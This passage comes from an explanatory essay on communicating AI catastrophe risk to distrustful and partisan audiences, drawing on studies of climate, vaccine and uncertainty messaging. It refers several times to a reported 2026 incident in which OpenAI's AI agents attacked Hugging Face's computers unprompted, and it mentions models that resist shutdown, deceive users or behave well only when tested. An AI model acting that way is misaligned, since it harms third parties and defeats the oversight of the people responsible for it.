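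The most specific charge came two weeks later from Pirate Wires, a technology publication. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted it on the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Coxon had said that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. Unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm whose clients include many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. One source added that the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. Smith (2026) covered the story on RedState, another conservative site, in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*.

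If the anonymous sources are right, Coxon misled people about his publicity, which would be a reason to trust his word less. It would also be evidence that AI safety advocates helped plan the timing. But having a publicist with clients in AI safety wouldn't show that Coxon was working for the Democrats, and the story offers no evidence that he was. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence would be just as informative whoever arranged Coxon's interviews.

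A party label may distort people's judgement more on a subject like AI than on one that has been partisan for years. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs* reports a study that measured how much Americans disliked the other party and then examined their opinions during the COVID-19 pandemic. This dislike had little effect on issues that were already political, where people had made up their minds, but it politicised apparently neutral ones. Most Americans have no fixed party position on AI catastrophe, so learning that the warning comes from the other side could still decide their view.

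### How climate change and vaccines became partisan

Republicans did not always doubt climate change. In 1988 George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". The parties disagreed more once an expensive remedy was proposed. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy. That autumn Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, which required rich countries to cut their emissions. *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate about Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000), by Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser, compares surveys of Americans taken before and after the campaign. Overall opinion had hardly changed, but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans had widened, mostly because the Democrats had become more certain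 that warming was real.

Republicans became more skeptical of climate science during the 2000s. In *The Politicization of Climate Change* (2011), Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap tracked answers to a Gallup question on whether the effects of global warming had already begun. Between 2001 and 2010, the share of Republicans who said yes fell from about half to under a third, while the share of Democrats rose from about 60% to 70%.

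With COVID-19 vaccines this took months instead of decades. Trump's administration had paid for their rapid development, and in the autumn of 2020 Kamala Harris said that she would not take a vaccine on Trump's word alone. After Joe Biden became president, a Democratic government was urging people to get vaccinated, and in September 2021 it announced a mandate for large employers. By that autumn about nine in ten Democrats and about six in ten Republicans had had a dose, according to the health research organisation KFF. By then a different party was recommending the vaccine, and the government no longer just offered it but planned to require it for many workers.

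*Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook, 2021) compared three similar countries facing the same disease and found much more political division over it in the United States, so the virus itself didn't make that division inevitable. Americans who doubted the danger also tended to distrust mainstream news outlets and trust conservative ones, which suggests that the two sides were hearing different things. In all three countries, people who reasoned better held fewer false beliefs about the virus.

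Concern about AI in late 2026 resembles concern about climate change just after Kyoto, rising on one political side and flat on the other. Democratic politicians have begun to take up the cause. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wants to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards. The clearest sign that AI is following the same path as climate change would be a fall in conservatives' concern on a question pollsters have asked before. Another would be a gap between the parties that is widest among people who know most about AI, as Kahan found for climate. A third would be Democrats and Republicans starting to disagree about plain facts, such as whether OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

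Researchers could test for solution aversion by describing the same danger to thousands of people and varying only the proposed remedy. Some would read that the remedy was an international treaty, others that it was export controls or stricter liability for companies, and all would then estimate the risk. To address Druckman and McGrath's objection, the researchers would have to attribute every version to the same author and ask participants how much they trusted that author.

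If AI risk becomes a partisan issue, the change may show in Congress before it shows in polls. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a conservative Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by more than 40 points, and other Republicans noticed. Politicians can still cross party lines on AI. In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make companies submit advanced AI systems for government testing, including for the risk of losing control of them. If Republicans like Hawley begin to lose primaries over such bills, their colleagues will have a reason to call the danger a hoax, whatever they believe.

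## Stating an uncertain risk to people who expect to be misled

Researchers who want to warn the public about AI have little say over which party takes up the cause, but they can choose how much doubt to admit. Politicians and officials usually admit very little, because they expect doubt to make the public trust them less. A speaker can put a range around a number, concede that other experts disagree, or volunteer facts that weaken their own case. Studies of all three, mostly on vaccines and official statistics, have found that whether trust falls depends on what the speaker admits.

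### Ranges and vague words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). The rest read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows each group's average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

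| | Figure alone | With a range | With a vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the people who reported it | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, the vague statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and trust in its source by 0.21. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and made almost no difference to trust in the source. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after an unemployment rate of 3.9% thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

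Readers may be partly right to distrust vague wording, since "somewhat higher or lower" tells them less than a range does. Even a very wide range seems to preserve trust if it comes with a best estimate. In one experiment, people still trusted the number when the text said that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. They trusted it less when the text gave only the range. People hostile to immigration trusted migration statistics less than others did, but adding a range did not widen the gap.

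All these figures describe the present or the past, and someone could in principle check them, for example by counting the unemployed. Nobody can check a probability of extinction that way, so the results may not carry over fully to AI.

### When experts disagree

Telling people that scientists disagree is more likely to do harm than giving them an error range or a probability. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments. Most of the harmful effects came from experiments that presented uncertainty as a dispute between scientists, and none of those experiments found a benefit. Error ranges and probabilities did no harm in the studies it reviewed. The harm from disagreement is usually slight, though. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen,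 2025) pooled 43 articles and found an average effect of −0.12 standard deviations.

People who hear that experts disagree have to guess why. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) asked 342 Americans about 56 forecasts, on subjects from terrorism to the economy. People who had less education, or who said they knew little about a subject, tended to attribute disagreement to incompetence. People who said they knew more suspected financial or ideological bias. Those who did best on tests of reasoning were more likely to attribute disagreement to the world being complex and random, although they also suspected bias.

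Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, asked people to explain real scientific disputes. In a dispute about nanotechnology, people who distrusted science rated every explanation as more likely than others did, including that the subject was too complicated. They don't seem to have weighed each explanation separately. In a dispute about dietary salt, distrust was linked mainly to explanations about scientists' interests and values.

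A heterodox listener who has read a lot about AI may therefore take "the experts are divided" to mean that some of them are biased. An honest speaker still has to say it, but can also say what the experts disagree about. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, superforecasters and AI specialists disagreed partly about how much anyone can learn from past events about an unprecedented one. A listener who knows this can explain the disagreement without assuming that either group is stupid or corrupt.

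### Facts that weaken the speaker's own case

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested openness about a vaccine's drawbacks on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read a description that stated the vaccine's disadvantages, such as being less effective than a flu vaccine, while others read vague reassurance, such as that its side effects were "acceptable". Openness about the disadvantages made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it left them with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

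In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, lead researcher Michael Bang Petersen called the hesitancy that follows openness "reason-based". Someone who hesitates because of a known side effect may reconsider on learning how rare it is, but officials have less to say to someone who only suspects them of hiding something.

Being open about harms and uncertainty may build the most trust among people who are hardest to convince. In an April 2021 experiment described by The Communication Initiative, researchers gave 2,928 British adults either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines, adapted from the National Health Service's website, or a balanced one that set out benefits, harms and gaps in the evidence. On average, people found the two messages equally trustworthy, but those who began with negative or neutral views of the vaccines found the balanced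 one more trustworthy.

But a speaker can also mislead people by expressing more doubt than the evidence supports. In 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was health secretary, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped saying that vaccines do not cause autism and began to say that a link could not be ruled out, according to the University of Erfurt. The evidence against a link is very strong. In an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, people who read the new version thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the agency less, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). An AI company could mislead people in the same way by calling a well-documented failure of its model "debated".

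### What a hidden doubt costs once people find out

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective, and half heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. Then everyone read that better research put the figure nearer to 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further, by 0.34 standard deviations, among those who had been told 60%. Willingness to have the vaccine followed the same pattern. Admitting uncertainty helped even though the new figure was outside the range the official had given.

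In a similar experiment, reported in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns showed 2,165 British adults either a range or a single figure about a vaccine, then gave them bad news that fell just inside the range. At first, people who had seen the range were no less willing to take the vaccine than those who had seen the single figure. After bad news about its effectiveness, they were more willing. The benefit was not statistically clear when the bad news was about side effects. Most participants were already keen on vaccination, so people who distrust vaccines might react differently.

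Official advice on masks in 2020 is an example of the same problem. On 29 February the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, tweeted that people should stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, but also that health workers needed them. Training and constant exposure to sick patients might explain why a mask would help a nurse more than a shopper, but Adams did not say so, and the tension between the two claims was obvious. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in public. In June Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, said officials had been worried about a shortage.

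Officials had a good scientific reason to change the advice, because evidence was growing that people without symptoms could spread the virus. But someone who already distrusted them could conclude that they had said something false to save masks for hospitals, and might also say false things about vaccines. In February Adams could have said that nobody knew how well masks protected the wearer, that hospitals were running short and that people should leave the masks for nurses. The April advice would not have contradicted that statement. But the statement might have led more people to hoard masks, which officials feared.

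Nobody can say how much the reversal reduced trust, because so much else happened in 2020. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group felt that key information was missing, including information about harms and uncertainties. People are not always right about what changed their minds, but these complaints are consistent with the experimental results.

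Climate science has a well-known case of overstated certainty. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's report, which had taken it from a magazine article. In November 2009 the Indian government published a paper that questioned how fast the glaciers were shrinking, and the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the panel admitted that its claim was poorly substantiated. A review by the world's science academies found that the panel had not properly considered some of the comments it received before publication.

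The glaciers are shrinking, and the mistake took up one paragraph of a report thousands of pages long. But critics still use it as an example, and Pachauri made it more damaging by insulting people who had doubts. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, found that Americans' trust in climate scientists fell between 2008 and 2010, mainly among conservatives and strong individualists. The researchers attributed much of this to emails that hackers had stolen from climate scientists, so the glacier mistake may have played only a small part.

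### What "10%" can mean

When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it should rain on about a tenth of the days with that forecast, and anyone can check this after a few hundred such days. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" is instead a degree of belief, because there is no collection of similar worlds in which to count the catastrophes. One way to define a degree of belief is to imagine two bets with the same prize. The first pays out if AI kills everyone within ten years, and the second if you draw the only black ball from a bag of ten. If we ignore the problem that nobody could collect on the first bet, a person who has no preference between the two believes that the chance of extinction is 10%.

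Unlike an unemployment figure, a 10% estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe already expresses doubt about what will happen. A range around that estimate, such as the 1% to 40% Carlsmith got when he varied his premises, shows how unsure the forecaster is of the estimate itself. Someone who has studied the question for years and someone who has guessed might both say 10%, but the guesser should be much quicker to change the figure when new evidence arrives.

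A listener also needs to know which outcome the speaker means, by when, and on what assumptions. Two people could both put the risk at 10% and still disagree a great deal. One may mean extinction within ten years if companies carry on as they are, while the other may mean any permanent loss of control, at any time, after allowing for whatever governments do to prevent it.

Many people who answer surveys probably have no number in mind until someone asks for one. In a study published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, from any cause. The median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20, when it asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds of 1 in X and gave examples, such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first answer is 750,000 times as high as the second.

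A person asked for a percentage may not think of going below 1%, while the lightning example draws attention to very small numbers. The study changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. AI researchers are probably more used to probabilities than most people, but they also answered in percentages in the 2023 survey that produced the widely cited 5% figure.

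### Whether to give a number at all

The best reason to state a risk as a number is that people interpret words so differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union or its allies would attack Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A number also lets listeners compare a risk with the cost of preventing it, and notice when a speaker quietly changes position. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes from van der Bles and colleagues' work that stating uncertainty in numbers is fine, because people lose some confidence in the number but not in its source. AI Impacts publishes such numbers itself, and the conclusion is safer for statistics than for degrees of belief.

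The argument against giving a number is that it looks like a measurement. Philip Ball complained that Hubinger's figure seemed "plucked out of thin air", which would make little sense as a complaint about someone who had only said "I'm very worried". People also drop the conditions attached to a number when they repeat it, as happened with Hubinger's. And if changing the format of a question can change the answer by a factor of 750,000, listeners have reason to wonder how reliable the answer is.

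These objections apply most strongly to a number given on its own. A speaker who has thought carefully about the risk can give a figure and call it a personal judgement. A speaker who hasn't would do better to admit that and describe what they would accept to avoid the danger. "I think the risk is high enough to justify delaying the next generation of models by two years" is clearer than "a real risk" and doesn't claim more precision than the speaker has.

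### A warning rewritten

The following warning is invented, but it resembles many that circulated in September 2026.

> Superintelligent AI could kill us all within ten years. The experts building it know this and are carrying on anyway. We must stop them before it is too late.

A researcher at an AI company who believed this could say instead:

> In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company's computers without anyone telling them to. The damage was small, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking. I think this happened because developers cannot yet choose exactly what their systems will try to do. If that is still true when systems are far more capable, they could take control from people permanently, and might kill everyone. I put the chance at about 10% by 2036 if companies carry on as they are. That is my judgement, not a calculation. Other AI researchers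 disagree. In a 2023 survey, half put the chance of something this bad at 5% or less, with no time limit. I would lower my figure to 2% or 3% if outside testers with full access spent two years trying to catch the newest models resisting shutdown or deceiving their users, and failed. I would raise it if models behaved well only when they could tell that someone was testing them. I own shares in an AI company.

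The new version begins with an event because listeners can look it up without trusting the speaker, whereas the first version relied on what experts "know". *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (Kim, 2025) compared these approaches in an experiment with 1,435 people, using articles about the effects of climate change on Miami. Readers accepted the message more when the article explained how scientists had reached their conclusions than when it relied on the scientists' authority. They did not become more supportive of climate policies, so a speaker who wants a particular law shouldn't count on this change to build support for it.

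The sentence about safeguards weakens the speaker's case, but a critic would mention the safeguards anyway. A listener who heard about them first from the critic might wonder what else the speaker had left out.

The words "I think" separate what was observed from what the speaker infers. A listener can then accept that the attack happened but attribute it to OpenAI's poor security, as Melanie Mitchell did. The original warning contains only a conclusion, so listeners can't respond to it this way.

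"Could kill every one of us" might mean a chance of 1% or 90%. The new version gives a figure, a date and an assumption about what companies will do. It also replaces the false claim that the experts know the danger, since many of them think it is small. Admitting that experts disagree may make the speaker somewhat less credible, but a distrustful listener can find the disagreement in minutes.

In the last paragraph, the speaker tells listeners what to watch for. A safe decade would be only weak evidence against a 10% risk, so a promise to reconsider if humanity was still alive in 2036 would have been less useful. Tests by outsiders would provide better evidence sooner. The sentence about shares doesn't make the rest more reliable, as the experiment with the jar of coins showed, but it lets listeners decide how much to discount the speaker's claims.

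The new version also leaves out the demand to stop the companies. Some listeners would doubt the danger because they disliked the remedy, and the speaker can argue for a remedy separately.

This warning is about six times as long as the original and much less frightening. A journalist who wanted a headline would probably quote the 10% and leave out the rest. The warning could also persuade fewer people, since adding brief counterarguments made readers less worried in one of AI Impacts' small polls.

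### When action is urgent

A campaigner might object that there isn't time to earn trust through openness. In Petersen and colleagues' experiments, openness about drawbacks reduced acceptance immediately, while greater trust would help mainly in a later crisis. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI could replace the best human researchers in 2027, the most important decisions may come before a reputation for honesty helps anyone. Uncertainty can also make people put off decisions, a reaction psychologists call ambiguity aversion. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues, 2021) lists distress and a heightened sense of risk among its other effects.

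The objection is correct that candour can reduce support, but the alternative has to work, and vague reassurance about vaccines did not raise acceptance even in the short term. The vaccine experiments did not test overstating a danger, which is different from playing one down and might well frighten more people at first.

How long exaggerating keeps its advantage depends on how soon people discover it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an exaggerated warning persuades 40 listeners in a hundred and a candid one persuades 30 each time. Once listeners discover the exaggeration, that speaker's later warnings persuade only 20. In total, the speaker who exaggerated is ahead after one warning, level after two and behind after three. AI policy will take more than one decision, and the companies' critics react quickly. They were questioning Dario Amodei's motives on the day his essay appeared.

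*The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*, a review of interview research on the 2009 pandemic, recommends being more open about uncertainty to build trust and get people to follow health advice. The interviews suggest that people notice when officials sound surer than the evidence allows, even in an emergency, but they can't show that more openness would have had those effects.

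Urgent action also requires less certainty than campaigners sometimes assume, just as salting a road can be worthwhile when frost is unlikely. If a 10% chance of catastrophe justifies slowing AI, a campaigner who believes the chance is 10% can say so and argue about the downsides of slowing down. But if only near-certainty would justify it, hiding the doubt would trick listeners into accepting a measure they had good reason to refuse.

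## Messengers, subjects and conversations

Some people who distrust experts dismiss even a candid warning from a researcher at an AI company because of where the researcher works. A communicator can look for a speaker these listeners already trust, start with a danger that already worries them, or answer their questions instead of delivering a prepared message. Researchers have tested all three approaches, though the best experiments on speakers concern climate change and vaccines.

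### Speakers the audience already trusts

In the summer of 2019, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues showed online videos about climate change for a month in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. They chose speakers who might appeal to conservatives: a retired Air Force general, an evangelical climate scientist, the Republican president of a think tank, and Bob Inglis, the congressman who lost his seat after proposing a carbon tax. The general talked about how rising seas affect military bases. The team randomly chose which zip codes got the videos, then surveyed 1,600 people, 540 of them Republicans.

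*Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021) presents the results. The Journalist's Resource reports that 40% of Republicans who got the videos said global warming was real, compared with 33% of those who didn't. It also reports that 41% of those who got the videos said warming would harm future generations, compared with 25% of those who didn't. Each group had perhaps 270 Republicans, so chance could plausibly explain the first gap but is very unlikely to explain the second. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted. According to Grist, they aimed the videos at conservatives with moderate views on climate change, who are easier to persuade than people who firmly reject it.

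A second analysis suggests that the videos put some people off. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues, 2021) used people's age, ethnicity and other characteristics to predict how they would react. In the tenth of the sample with the worst predicted reactions, who were mostly white and middle-aged, belief in warming was 45 percentage points lower among people who got the videos than among those who didn't. That figure is probably much too high. The sampling method allowed the same person to appear in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. In a simpler calculation in the same paper, the effect was close to zero among white people, and belief fell by about six to eight points among people aged 45 to 64.

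Goldberg's videos combined a sympathetic speaker with an argument written for conservatives, and the comparison group got neither, so the experiment can't show how much the speaker mattered. *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (Chu, Pink and Willer, 2021) came closer to isolating the speaker's effect. In that study, 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians watched a video in which Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, answered questions about the COVID-19 vaccines. Half also learned that Collins and many other doctors were religious. On a 100-point scale, this raised their trust in Collins by 8.4 points but their intention to get vaccinated by only about 1.5. The effects were largest among the most religious.

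Politicians are riskier messengers than doctors. In October 2020, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (*Endorsements vs. information*, 2025) asked Americans whether they would take a hypothetical vaccine, and told some of them who had endorsed it. Donald Trump's endorsement cut the share willing to take it by nine percentage points, because it put Democrats off and attracted only strong Republicans. Six months later, endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama each cut willingness by about ten points among people still unvaccinated. In ten experiments with 85,191 people, factual information sometimes had no effect, but when it did, it moved Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts. For example, a few sentences about an expected winter surge raised willingness to get a booster by more than eight points.

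A politician may be more persuasive when only supporters are listening. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) found that unvaccinated Trump voters were more likely to say they would get vaccinated after watching Trump recommend it. In *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) measured actual vaccinations. They spent nearly $100,000 on YouTube advertisements in 1,014 counties, showing clips of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. They estimated that the advertisements produced 103 extra vaccinations per county, or about one for every dollar spent. But if the advertisements had done nothing, chance would still have produced an increase that large about one time in ten. The effect also seemed weaker in the counties where Trump was most popular,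 which one would not expect if his supporters were simply following him.

Unlike a stranger in a video, local leaders remain in the community after they deliver a message. *Effects of engaging communities in decision-making and action* (Oyo-Ita, Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues, 2021) describes a programme in Nigeria that trained village heads and clergy in four areas to promote childhood vaccines, and compares these areas with four others. In the programme areas, more children received at least one vaccine and more received the measles vaccine on time, but the share who were up to date with all their vaccines did not clearly improve. The programme also trained health workers and revived local health committees, so the gains can't all be attributed to the leaders.

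These experiments suggest that a familiar speaker can more easily get people to listen than to agree. That could still help with AI, because Americans doubt AI scientists' goodwill much more than their competence. A shared faith or background is some evidence of goodwill, though not that the speaker is right about AI. Collins had both expertise and faith, so the closest equivalent would be a machine-learning researcher who goes to the listener's church or served in the same army, rather than a pastor with no expertise in AI.

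### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. Its signers included Steve Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan.

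No published study appears to measure whether the statement changed anyone's mind. The institute polled Americans about superintelligence shortly before the statement came out, so that poll can't show its effect. The nearest evidence comes from Baxter-King and colleagues, who told some people in October 2020 that both Trump and Anthony Fauci had endorsed the vaccine. Trump's endorsement alone divided the parties, and Fauci's alone raised willingness to get vaccinated by more than five points, but the joint endorsement did neither. A list that includes both Bannon and Rice may similarly stop readers from treating a ban as one party's idea without persuading many of them to support it. Researchers could test this by showing people the same text with different signers.

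Bannon and Hinton are unlikely to have copied their opinions from each other, so in one way their agreement counts for more than agreement between two colleagues. But Bannon has no expertise in AI, so only Hinton's signature bears on whether superintelligence would be dangerous. The two men also may not agree about the danger, because the statement's introduction listed several worries, from economic obsolescence to extinction, and signers did not have to say which they shared. Bannon's signature does show a conservative listener that someone can support a ban without trusting the AI establishment.

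### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Campaigners also have to decide which danger to mention first. On 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the statement came out, the Seismic Foundation tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

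The team used a best-worst method, also known as maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, picked at random. They chose which message was most likely and which was least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. A message scores above zero if people chose it as most likely more often than as least likely, and zero if the two balance out. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. People who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks, and this method prevents that by making them choose.

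Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, coming fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist, so three sentences may not represent a whole subject fairly.

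A ranking can't show how many people would act, because people have to call some of the 18 messages the best and some the worst even if they would sign a petition after reading any of them, or ignore them all. People in the team's focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, but they thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw jobs as a reason for political action.

The test also measured motivation rather than belief. A person can think AI might well end humanity and not see how a petition would help. The low score for existential risk is therefore no evidence that people find the power-seeking argument unconvincing, or that the argument is wrong.

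The Seismic team campaigns on AI risk and wanted to find out what would mobilise people. This is a reason to check its method, but not an obvious reason for it to favour jobs over extinction, since the team takes extinction seriously. The date is a bigger problem, because in October 2025 OpenAI's agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had not resigned. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people have no experience to connect them with, though they admit they have no direct experimental evidence for this. The Hugging Face attack may have given people some of that experience, as it seemed to in Engagious's focus groups in the summer of 2026, so the same 18 messages might now rank in a different order.

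### Whether extinction distracts from everything else

Some critics think campaigners should stop talking about extinction whether or not it works. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, complained about discussion of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to this objection, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, turns that debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist. Critics say these effects together draw attention away from harms such as biased software and invasions of privacy.

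They found little support for any of the four. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment and probably for much of the worry. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. One governor's decisions don't prove much about politicians in general, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right.

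Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether the objection holds for ordinary readers. In three rounds between February and June 2024, people in the United States and Britain read five news headlines about AI's existential threat, its present harms or its benefits, or read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

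Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently change their views on present harms, which they still considered more likely. In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten. This difference was borderline statistically significant and did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

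The main results come from separate ratings of each risk, so participants could express strong concern about all of them, whereas legislators have to choose which to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

### Talking about jobs to win support for something else

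Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about AI's effects on jobs and children will produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Parents outraged by a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot might demand safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. Governments could then apply those rules to more dangerous systems too.

A distrustful listener could fairly call this a bait and switch. Someone who joins a campaign to protect jobs may discover that its organisers mainly want to stop superintelligence, and wonder what else they left out. The plan is in a published paper, so opponents can easily find it, and reporters have already looked into who arranged Coxon's interviews. Discovery of the plan would do the most damage among people who expected a hidden agenda, because it would prove them right.

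One defence of choosing different arguments for different audiences is that it doesn't require anyone to lie. AI can threaten jobs and children as well as humanity, and political movements usually include people with different reasons for wanting the same law. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who spoke to Fortune, was worried about self-driving trucks. A campaigner who starts with trucks when talking to Theusch is showing ordinary courtesy by responding to what he cares about.

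Whether the approach is honest depends on how the listener would react to learning the rest. If Theusch would still support a law after hearing that its sponsors were mainly worried about extinction, they have not tricked him, but they have if they must keep quiet about extinction to keep his support. They can avoid the problem by saying early on that they also fear something worse and that the law is partly meant to prevent it. This might lose them some supporters, but they would probably lose those people anyway when a critic told them.

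The choice of subject also affects which laws people ask for. Theusch might reasonably want retraining, unemployment pay or a requirement for a human driver, but none of these would stop an AI system from taking power. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign about children could end with age limits on chatbots. To find out what a campaign is really for, a listener can ask whether its organisers would consider such an outcome a victory.

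### Conversations that change minds

Someone writing a message in advance has to guess what readers doubt. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand avoided this by first asking 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model instructed to change their minds by responding to that evidence. Others discussed an unrelated topic with it.

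The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief fell even among people who said the theory was important to their view of the world. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false. Many believers may never have met anyone who knew enough to answer them, whereas psychologists had often assumed that people hold such theories to satisfy emotional needs, which would make evidence useless.

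Later experiments tested why the conversations worked. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants they were talking to a human expert, and it made no clear difference. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, described earlier, an AI did about as well when it only supplied facts, and clearly worse when it had to persuade without evidence. So relevant information seems to matter more than the supposed speaker or the rhetoric.

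This is encouraging for anyone who wants to discuss AI risk with a sceptic, but the task is different. Investigators have established a great deal about the September 11 attacks, which a model can look up, but no one has established whether a superintelligence would seek power. An honest conversation could correct a mistake about what Coxon claimed or what happened at Hugging Face, but it would then reach questions on which experts disagree. People who distrust AI companies also have a particular reason to be wary of answers about AI from a company's chatbot, because the company has an interest in those answers.

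Making an AI more persuasive may also make it less truthful. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Telling a model to fill its answers with facts and evidence was among the most effective ways to make it persuasive, but it also led to more errors. With those instructions, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. People who are impressed by the number of facts a chatbot gives should probably check some of them.

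### Whether the method would work for a false claim

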